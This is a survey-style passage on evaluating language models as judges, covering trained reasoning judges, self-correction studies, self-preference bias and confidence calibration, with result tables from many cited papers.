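Qwen3's reasoning mode comes from training on problems such as mathematics, and the on/off results show that this skill carries over to judging. Asking models without such training to reason may not improve their judgements. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) asked two older models to judge RewardBench pairs with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered Llama-3-8B's by 10 points. In RewardBench's Safety category, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 50.8%.

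The researchers then trained both models to reason about judgements. They began with 707 varied pairs, chosen partly because a judge often got them wrong. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each pair, and the researchers kept only the short explanation at the end. They trained the models on these examples, then on thousands of pairs with known preferences. In one version, a model wrote several judgements of the same pair, and reinforcement learning rewarded the right verdicts and penalized replies in the wrong format. In the other, a second model supplied explanations leading to both right and wrong verdicts, and the researchers trained the judge to favor those that led to the right one.

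The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench. The last three rows use the same preference dataset for training.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted to reason | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Trained on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Trained to give direct verdicts | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Trained as a classifier, which outputs only a score | 83.9 | 77.3 |
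| Fully trained to reason (Think-J) | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Training improved accuracy considerably, but reasoning may not account for most of the gain. For each model, one of the judges trained without reasoning scored within 0.2 points of Think-J for Llama and 1.8 points for Qwen. Huang and colleagues also reported the better of their two training versions, which slightly favors their method. The advantage of reasoning was that it worked on both models, while the classifier did well only on Llama and direct verdicts only on Qwen. Trained reasoning also handled noisy data better. Training on the lowest-quality preference data pushed the classifier's accuracy below chance, while Think-J's remained fairly stable.

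Longer reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. After reinforcement learning, Llama's accuracy was 84.1% when the researchers used the short explanations and 78.7% when they kept DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning traces. They suggest that most comparisons depend on one key factor, so finding it matters more for a judge than working through every detail.

### Frontier models and open-ended work

The studies that compared judging with and without reasoning used small models and mostly cases with a clear right answer. In open-ended work, even experts may disagree about which response is better, and much larger models can be poor at matching the experts' preferences.

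*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers' first preferences agreed only 53% of the time, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores supported these preferences about 77% of the time.

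The models had to predict which proposal the researcher had scored higher. At their highest tested settings, 19 models were right between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but was only narrowly above chance. The other 18 models' scores were close enough to 50% that guessing could explain them. These included Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%), which were among the strongest models on other kinds of work. The results show that capable reasoners can judge poorly, but they don't show whether reasoning helped.

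In a separate test, Baig and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each one alone. No other model improved in both settings. Even at low effort, the models wrote a paragraph of 80 to 120 words before giving a probability, so the test compared more reasoning with less.

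Fable 5's gain of 12 points amounts to only 11 more correct verdicts, and each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. With so many models in the test, one could have improved by chance. The similar gain in both settings makes chance less likely, but the settings used the same pairs, so they are not independent. Extra reasoning also generally helped less when the prompt asked for the model's own opinion than when it asked the model to predict the researcher's.

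Giving Fable 5 the researchers' scoring rubric raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%, about as much as extra reasoning did. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 15 points from the rubric, while Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained 1 to 5. As with safety refusals, the judge needs information about what the people setting the standard care about, which reasoning alone may not provide.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The results may therefore apply more to quick assessments than to careful review.

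Each proposal responded to a question about a research need. The models also gave weight to how well the proposals answered these questions, although judges were instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals responded to the same question, 42% of the models' explanations appeared to depend on how well they answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

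Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that leaving irrelevant material out of a judging prompt may work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

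## Asking a model to check its own answer

If a gap in a model's knowledge led to a wrong answer, that gap is still there when the model checks the answer. Many studies also have the model replace answers it finds faulty, which is called self-correction. This requires the model to both notice an error and find a better answer, so a change in accuracy after self-correction is only indirect evidence of how well the model checks its answers.

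### How to set up the check

The main procedures differ in what the model sees:

| Procedure | What the model sees | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Review in the same conversation | The question and its own earlier reply | "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." |
| New prompt, answer only | The question and the final answer, as text to assess | "Is the proposed answer correct?" |
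| New prompt, reasoning attached | The question, the original reasoning and the answer | The same, with a label on the reasoning |
| Step-by-step check | The question and the reasoning up to one step, in a separate call for each step | "Is the last step correct?" |

Any of these can include an instruction to reason before the verdict.

Having a model review its answer in the same conversation is the easiest option to set up, but models tend to leave errors in their own output uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* found that this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Forcing models to continue with a word that usually introduces a correction reduced it by 89.3%, so models could often fix their errors but did not begin to do so unprompted. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends a new session, although it did not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

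### Why a check can repeat the error

Checking an answer in a new session hides who wrote it but does not remove the cause of any error. Reasoning through the question again may catch a calculation error, but if the model has a fact wrong or misinterprets the question, the new reasoning will probably support the same wrong answer.

Seeing the original reasoning can make it harder for a model to catch its own error, because later steps may follow sensibly from an early mistake. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The model first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story about a fan called Amanda Kessel. The right answer was Lisa Stelly. Nothing in the later reasoning contradicted the first mistake, so a judge would have needed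 to know the facts to reject the answer.

### Models that favor their own output

Judges can still be lenient towards their own wrong answers when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passed a particular test. For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, the first rate was 1.7 times the second for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 times for GPT-5. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and could have been due to chance.

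The figure for GPT-5 may reflect repeated errors as well as favoritism. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, and its few mistakes may have come from problems that it misunderstood both when answering and when judging. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult all 12 judges found them, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5 is still possible. In either case, a model checking its own answer misses errors that an unrelated judge might catch.

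More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following test. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer helps even less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing the models' names made this bias only about 8% smaller.

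### When self-correction raises accuracy

Self-correction helps only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, express this as:

new accuracy = old accuracy × share of right answers kept + (1 − old accuracy) × share of wrong answers fixed

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones:

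- Starting at 60% accuracy: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63.
- Starting at 80% accuracy: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79.

Suppose a model's review of its own answers changes 5% of the right ones to wrong and 15% of the wrong ones to right. The review raises accuracy from 60% to 63%, but lowers it from 80% to 79% because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. If the two shares stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy toward 0.15 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 75% from either starting point. Yang and colleagues used a single round of self-correction to predict accuracy over later rounds, and their predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. A developer who has some questions with known answers can therefore run one round and estimate whether more would help.

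### The 2023 self-correction experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice common sense (CommonsenseQA) and factual questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer in the same conversation, and answered again using its own feedback. It then reviewed and answered once more. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA sets, and the other models answered 200 questions from each.

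| Model | GSM8K: before, one round, two rounds (%) | CommonsenseQA: before, one round, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9, 75.1, 74.7 | 75.8, 38.1, 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5, 91.5, 89.0 | 82.0, 79.5, 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5, 88.0, 90.0 | 84.0, 81.5, 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0, 43.5, 36.5 | 64.0, 37.5, 36.5 |

On 100 HotpotQA questions, two rounds lowered GPT-3.5's score from 26% to 25% and GPT-4's from 49% to 43%.

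GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers when asked to review them. When it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. In CommonsenseQA, the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards one of them.

Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the known answers to stop the process whenever the model was right, but a developer who already had those answers would not need the check. When stopped this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

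Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the researchers put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

### Neutral wording and second answers

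The 2023 results depended partly on how the researchers asked for the review. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that "find problems" implies that the answer is wrong. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When asked to find problems, it responded that snakes also live elsewhere and changed its answer to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

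They ran the models at temperature zero on six benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Before review (%) | After "find problems" (%) | After neutral prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 | 89.09 | 80.52 | 89.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 74.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 56.06 |

Neutral wording prevented most of the damage, but its average gains were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and each question needed two additional prompts. Wording also doesn't fully explain the 2023 results. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 lost accuracy in those tests even though they ran at temperature zero, with a prompt that allowed for the answer being "either correct or incorrect". However, Liu and colleagues consider even those words a source of bias.

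GPT-3.5's self-correction got worse as the temperature rose, but GPT-4's hardly changed. The researchers think this is because GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict first, when it was still uncertain, whereas GPT-4 reasoned first and based its verdict on that reasoning.

Much of the benefit of a review may come from the reasoning it prompts. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, a review that asked for reasons before the verdict raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% with no review when it reasoned before its first answer.

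Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested a simpler challenge. Models gave a direct answer and were then told "Please think again carefully". In one task they judged whether one event caused another, and in the other they judged whether an argument was logically valid.

| Model | Causal judgement: first, second answer (%) | Formal fallacies: first, second answer (%) |
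|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67, 66 | 62, 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70, 60 | 66, 45 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68, 45 | 68, 33 |

On formal fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones. Each question had only two options, so changing a wrong answer made it right and changing a right answer made it wrong. Accuracy therefore fell from 66% to 45% (0.66 × 0.17 + 0.34 × 0.98). A user who challenged only the wrong answers would see nearly all of them corrected and might conclude that the model was good at finding its own mistakes. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's cues.

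The wording again made a large difference. On causal judgement, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after the simple challenge, but 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then described double-checking as routine. The researchers also told the models to be brief, so these results show how the models react to being challenged more than how well they can check an answer by reasoning.

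When a model changes its answer, the change can still be a useful warning that the original may be wrong. On causal judgement, 89% of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo kept were right, compared with 58% of the original answers that it changed. A developer could send those cases to a person instead of accepting the new answers.

### Critiques before revisions

Constitutional AI, the Anthropic training method described earlier, also had a model revise its own responses to make them less harmful. The model first wrote a critique of what was harmful in its response, then rewrote the response. In one sample, it had suggested an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi. Its critique noted that this invaded the neighbor's privacy, and its revision advised against it.

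The researchers also asked for revisions without critiques to test whether the critique step was necessary. Critiques made small models' revisions noticeably less harmful and large models' revisions always slightly less harmful. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

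These results are based on a preference model's scores, which may not match people's preferences. The task also favored revision. The prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful responses, so many first responses needed changing, and revising all of them put fewer good responses at risk. On mathematics problems that a model usually gets right, a revision based on a mistaken critique does much more harm.

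### Newer models and reasoning models

Recent models do better when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models at temperature zero. One benchmark, SAT, required finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to verify. The others included difficult reasoning tasks (BBEH) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These are results for three of the models:

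| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: before, after (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1: before, after (%) | Gemini Pro: before, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6, 93.6 | 78.6, 92.7 | 97.0, 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8, 31.9 | 35.3, 47.0 | 80.9, 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0, 34.5 | 39.0, 42.8 | 84.0, 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0, 13.5 | 13.5, 20.0 | 34.2, 35.4 |

The Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's gains were small, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning towards its first answer.

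Self-correction helped more when answers were easier to verify. On SAT, Haiku fixed 17.9% of all its answers and made no right answers wrong. On multiple-choice BBEH, it fixed 12.75% and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the BBEH subtasks, the average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification, as rated by two judge models. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with sampling several answers and taking a vote, which might have improved accuracy more for the same compute. In the 2023 tests, with nine GPT-3.5 answers to each GSM8K question, a majority vote reached 88.2% accuracy, while debate between copies of the model reached 83.0%.

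When reasoning models check their work unprompted, they mostly confirm the answer they already have. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what these models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of these reflections repeated the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reasoning training can make a model much better at recovering from an obvious mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued the solution with the error presented as its own writing.

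| Model | GSM8K, no planted error (%) | GSM8K, planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 |

In one case, Llama used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem. QwQ's score fell to 24.0% when a different model had written the start of the solution, which suggests that its checking depended on a familiar style. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier for a model to spot than its own. A changed decimal point contradicts the question, while a natural error often reflects something the model treats as true.

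### Attaching the reasoning, and the base-rate trap

A developer who wants a finished answer checked must also decide whether to show the judge the original reasoning. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 500 questions from each of several datasets, then had judges assess either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise. They did not reason before replying, so the experiment tests only the effect of seeing the original reasoning.

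On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. On GSM8K, 94.0% were.

| Judge and dataset | Reasoning shown | All answers passed (%) | Agreement with the truth (%) | Right answers passed (%) | Wrong answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | No | 57.8 | 58.2 | 84.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Yes | 88.0 | 33.2 | 95.7 | 85.7 |
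| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Natural Questions | No | 43.0 | 75.8 | 90.5 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Natural Questions | Yes | 18.8 | 84.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | No | 74.0 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Yes | 99.0 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 86.7 |

The last two columns require a conversion because the paper reports errors as shares of all answers. Its "overconfidence" of 65.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions means that 65.8% of all answers were wrong answers that Qwen passed. Since 76.8% of all answers were wrong, Qwen passed 65.8 ÷ 76.8 = 85.7% of the wrong ones.

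Judging by agreement alone, showing the reasoning hurt Qwen badly on Natural Questions and helped it greatly on GSM8K. But with the reasoning in view, Qwen passed about 86% of wrong answers on both datasets. Agreement went in opposite directions because of the base rate, the share of answers that were right to begin with:

agreement = share right × right answers passed + share wrong × wrong answers rejected

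- Natural Questions: 0.232 × 0.957 + 0.768 × 0.143 = 0.332.
- GSM8K: 0.940 × 0.998 + 0.060 × 0.133 = 0.946.

With the reasoning, Qwen's score for judging GSM8K answers rose by 19 points to 94.6%, but it became almost useless as a filter for wrong answers. It passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. A judge that passed every answer would score 94.0%, only three questions fewer than Qwen.

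Accuracy can also mislead when most answers are wrong. A judge that rejected every answer on Natural Questions would score 76.8%, slightly more than Claude did without the reasoning. The reasoning did improve Claude's score to 84.0%, but Claude then rejected 44% of the right answers.

Tu and colleagues also tested two versions of MATH500, a set of competition problems. On the full set, where 84.8% of Qwen's answers were right, showing the reasoning raised Qwen's agreement from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, it lowered agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

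Seeing a model's reasoning affected capable judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the Natural Questions answers, showing its reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement from 90.0% to 55.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement when judging its own answers fell from 80.4% to 49.0%, and it marked 95.8% of them as correct although only 46.4% were. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is persuasive even when it is wrong.

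Another test supports the idea that judges respond to how the reasoning reads. The researchers inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen's reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but the share that Qwen passed fell from 91.0% to 61.0%.

Attaching the reasoning to a new prompt also had much the same effect as judging in the same reply. In a separate run on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B judged 61.4% of its answers correct in the same reply, 61.7% in a new prompt with the reasoning and 53.7% in a new prompt without it. The effect was much smaller than in the main test, and agreement hardly changed, so the harm can vary a lot between samples. The paper's HotpotQA figures for Claude are unusable because they contradict each other and several are identical to those for Llama3-8B.

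### Checking one step at a time

A developer can also have the judge examine each step of the reasoning, which makes it harder to approve a solution based on a general impression. *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2025) did this without worked examples. The answering prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" and "Step 1:" so that the model would number its steps. The judge then saw the question and the solution so far, and decided whether the latest step was correct. It had to choose "Yes" or "No" immediately in one version, while in the other its reply began with "Let's double-check step by step."

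Two small models, SOLAR 10.7B and Phi-3 Mini, wrote the solutions and also judged them. A solution passed only if the judge approved every step. The test used 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, so a judge could not score well by approving everything.

| Judge | Verdict | Accuracy (%) | Right solutions passed (%) | Wrong solutions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR | Direct | 55.8 | 98.8 | 87.3 |
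| SOLAR | Reasoning first | 83.9 | 93.1 | 25.3 |
| Phi-3 | Direct | 59.8 | 96.9 | 77.3 |
| Phi-3 | Reasoning first | 75.2 | 90.2 | 39.8 |

These results are strong evidence that a zero-shot reasoning instruction can improve a check, since the judges saw the same solutions with and without it. Without the instruction, they approved almost all of the solutions. On CommonsenseQA, however, both judges scored about 50% with the instruction, which is no better than chance.

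Requiring every step to pass increases the chance of rejecting a correct solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 11% of correct six-step solutions (1 − 0.98⁶). Checking steps individually also requires a separate call to the judge for each one.

Even an accurate check may not be the best use of the compute it requires. When SOLAR generated 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem, a majority vote gave 84.9% accuracy. Removing the solutions that failed the check before voting gave 85.0%, and choosing the solution with the highest verification score gave only 79.9%. The check helped more when SOLAR produced a single solution, generating several versions of each step and continuing from the highest-scoring one. This raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%.

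## Asking a model how confident it is

A developer can ask a model for a confidence figure along with each answer. Having the model reason first made these figures much more accurate in some experiments, but in others it raised the model's stated confidence in wrong answers.

### Four ways to get a figure

Before or after the model reasons, the developer can read a token probability or ask the model to state its confidence.

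| Figure | How to get it | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, direct answer | Ask for the answer at once and read the probability of its letter | How strongly the question alone points to that answer |
| Token probability after reasoning | Let the model reason, then read the probability of the letter | Which answer the reasoning reached |
| Stated confidence before reasoning | Show the question and ask how likely the model is to solve it | The chance of solving the question |
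| Stated confidence after reasoning | Ask once the model has written its answer | The chance that this answer is right |

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it reasons from its confidence afterwards. Suppose a model solves a question on 6 of 10 runs. Before it reasons, the right figure is 60% every time. After it reasons, the ideal figure is close to 100% on the six successful runs and close to 0% on the other four. A gap between the two figures is therefore not a sign of a fault.

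Another reason token probabilities and stated confidence disagree is that models, like people, tend to state round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies on one test, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

The two figures may also draw on different information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal states contain a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

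Neither stated confidence nor token probability is better for every purpose. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities do, unless training has calibrated it. But for GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. These two findings are compatible because calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, which is separate from how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

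The best signal also varies by model. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly, then reason only when their confidence was low. The study compared stated confidence, P(True), perplexity (based on the average probability of the answer's tokens), and the margin between the two most probable tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, the margin and perplexity worked best, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than choosing at random which questions to reason about. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) worked best. For Qwen3-8B, no signal consistently beat random choice. With a suitable signal, models could reason 25–30% less often at about the same accuracy.

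### Wording the request

Two early papers, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), tested prompts that ask a model to state its confidence, including some that also ask it to reason. Yoon and colleagues later tried two of these prompts on four non-reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters. One prompt asks for four candidate answers, each with its own confidence. The other asks for a confidence figure after each of four reasoning steps and uses the last one. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the four-candidate prompt raised expected calibration error (ECE) for all four models, and the stepwise prompt lowered it for three. With either prompt, all four models still had a higher ECE than a comparable reasoning model.

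For their main tests, Yoon and colleagues used a prompt with three instructions:

1. Reason step by step to an answer.
2. Go back over that reasoning and assess how much confidence it deserves.
3. Choose one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

Some reasoning models usually skipped the second step, so the researchers started it for them.

When two reasoning models could write any number instead of choosing a class, their ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184 for R1-Distill-Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.080 for GLM-Z1. However, their AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.806 and from 0.777 to 0.832, respectively. Free numbers may therefore suit a developer who only needs to rank answers, while classes are safer if someone will read the figure as a probability.

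Unrelated text in the prompt can also raise a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B rated its confidence in almost finished solutions to competition mathematics problems. The reasoning stayed the same, and only the text before the problem changed. The model gave its highest rating to 62.0% of the solutions when the problem stood alone, to 68.0% after 128 tokens of irrelevant text, and to 90.4% after 16,000 tokens of it, taken from Shakespeare's plays. An agent that asks for confidence at the end of a long session may get inflated ratings for the same reason, so it is safer to ask in a short prompt that contains only the question, the reasoning and the answer.

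### Token probabilities after step-by-step reasoning

The clearest evidence that reasoning can harm confidence comes from the few-shot MMLU test by Fu and colleagues, in which reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter more on wrong answers than on right ones. These are the ECE figures:

| Model | All questions: direct, reasoning | Same answer both times: direct, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
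| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11, 0.28 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.22, 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.14, 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.09 |

The two GPT models improved overall but got worse on the questions where their answer stayed the same. Simple arithmetic explains this. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so:

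change in ECE = rise in confidence − rise in accuracy

Over all questions, the GPT models' accuracy rose by more than their confidence. Where the answer did not change, accuracy could not rise, so when reasoning raised the confidence of an already overconfident model, its ECE on those questions almost inevitably got worse. The result still shows that all seven models grew more confident in answers they would have given anyway, and that the extra confidence was unjustified.

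On questions about history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy or even reduced it, but considerably increased confidence in wrong answers.

The probability a model gives after reasoning still carries some information. On one question about morally wrong acts, a model reasoned coherently to the wrong option and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. But a developer who sent only answers below 90% to a person for review would have missed this error, so a threshold chosen for direct answers is of little use once the model reasons.

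A model's confidence can also rise when the reasoning adds nothing. When asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a model wrongly described bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning first.

Michael and colleagues had planned to compare the calibration of token probabilities with that of stated confidence, but concluded that reasoning made the comparison unsound. The cause is the same sharpening that affects a judge's verdict after a reasoning trace.

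### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Results for stated confidence are more favorable. Yoon and colleagues reported that reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 comparisons, though the true count is probably a little lower. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for the ordinary Qwen2.5, which makes a fourth loss for the reasoning models. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode also have identical figures, so six of the comparisons have no data of their own. Leaving out Qwen3's six gives 26 of 30.

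A side experiment compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, using verbal confidence classes with no numbers attached. On TriviaQA, thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%. On NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.246 and accuracy hardly changed.

In other models too, better confidence estimates don't always come with better accuracy. GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% of NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a better AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). A developer might therefore prefer a reasoning model even for simple factual questions if reliable confidence estimates matter more than a few points of accuracy.

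Reasoning models are still overconfident on hard questions. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely reported confidence below 55%. This did little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it answered 73% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042. But on NonambigQA it answered only 49% correctly, and its ECE was 0.195.

### Which parts of the reasoning help

Both the reasoning models and the ordinary models in these comparisons wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence figure before they began reasoning, then stopped them at ten points during it to ask again. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily in most cases, while the ordinary models showed no consistent gain and a few got worse.

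To find out what made the difference, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model for its confidence again, given the edited traces.

| Trace before the confidence figure | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
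| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the model's reasoning about its own confidence made little difference, while removing its exploration of alternatives and its backtracking did the most harm. On TriviaQA, the linear reasoning that remained gave an expected calibration error (ECE) no better than with no reasoning, though it still helped somewhat with ranking.

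One question was which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the complete trace, the model considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark. The edited trace kept only the case for Denmark, so it gave the model no sign that the answer had been in doubt.

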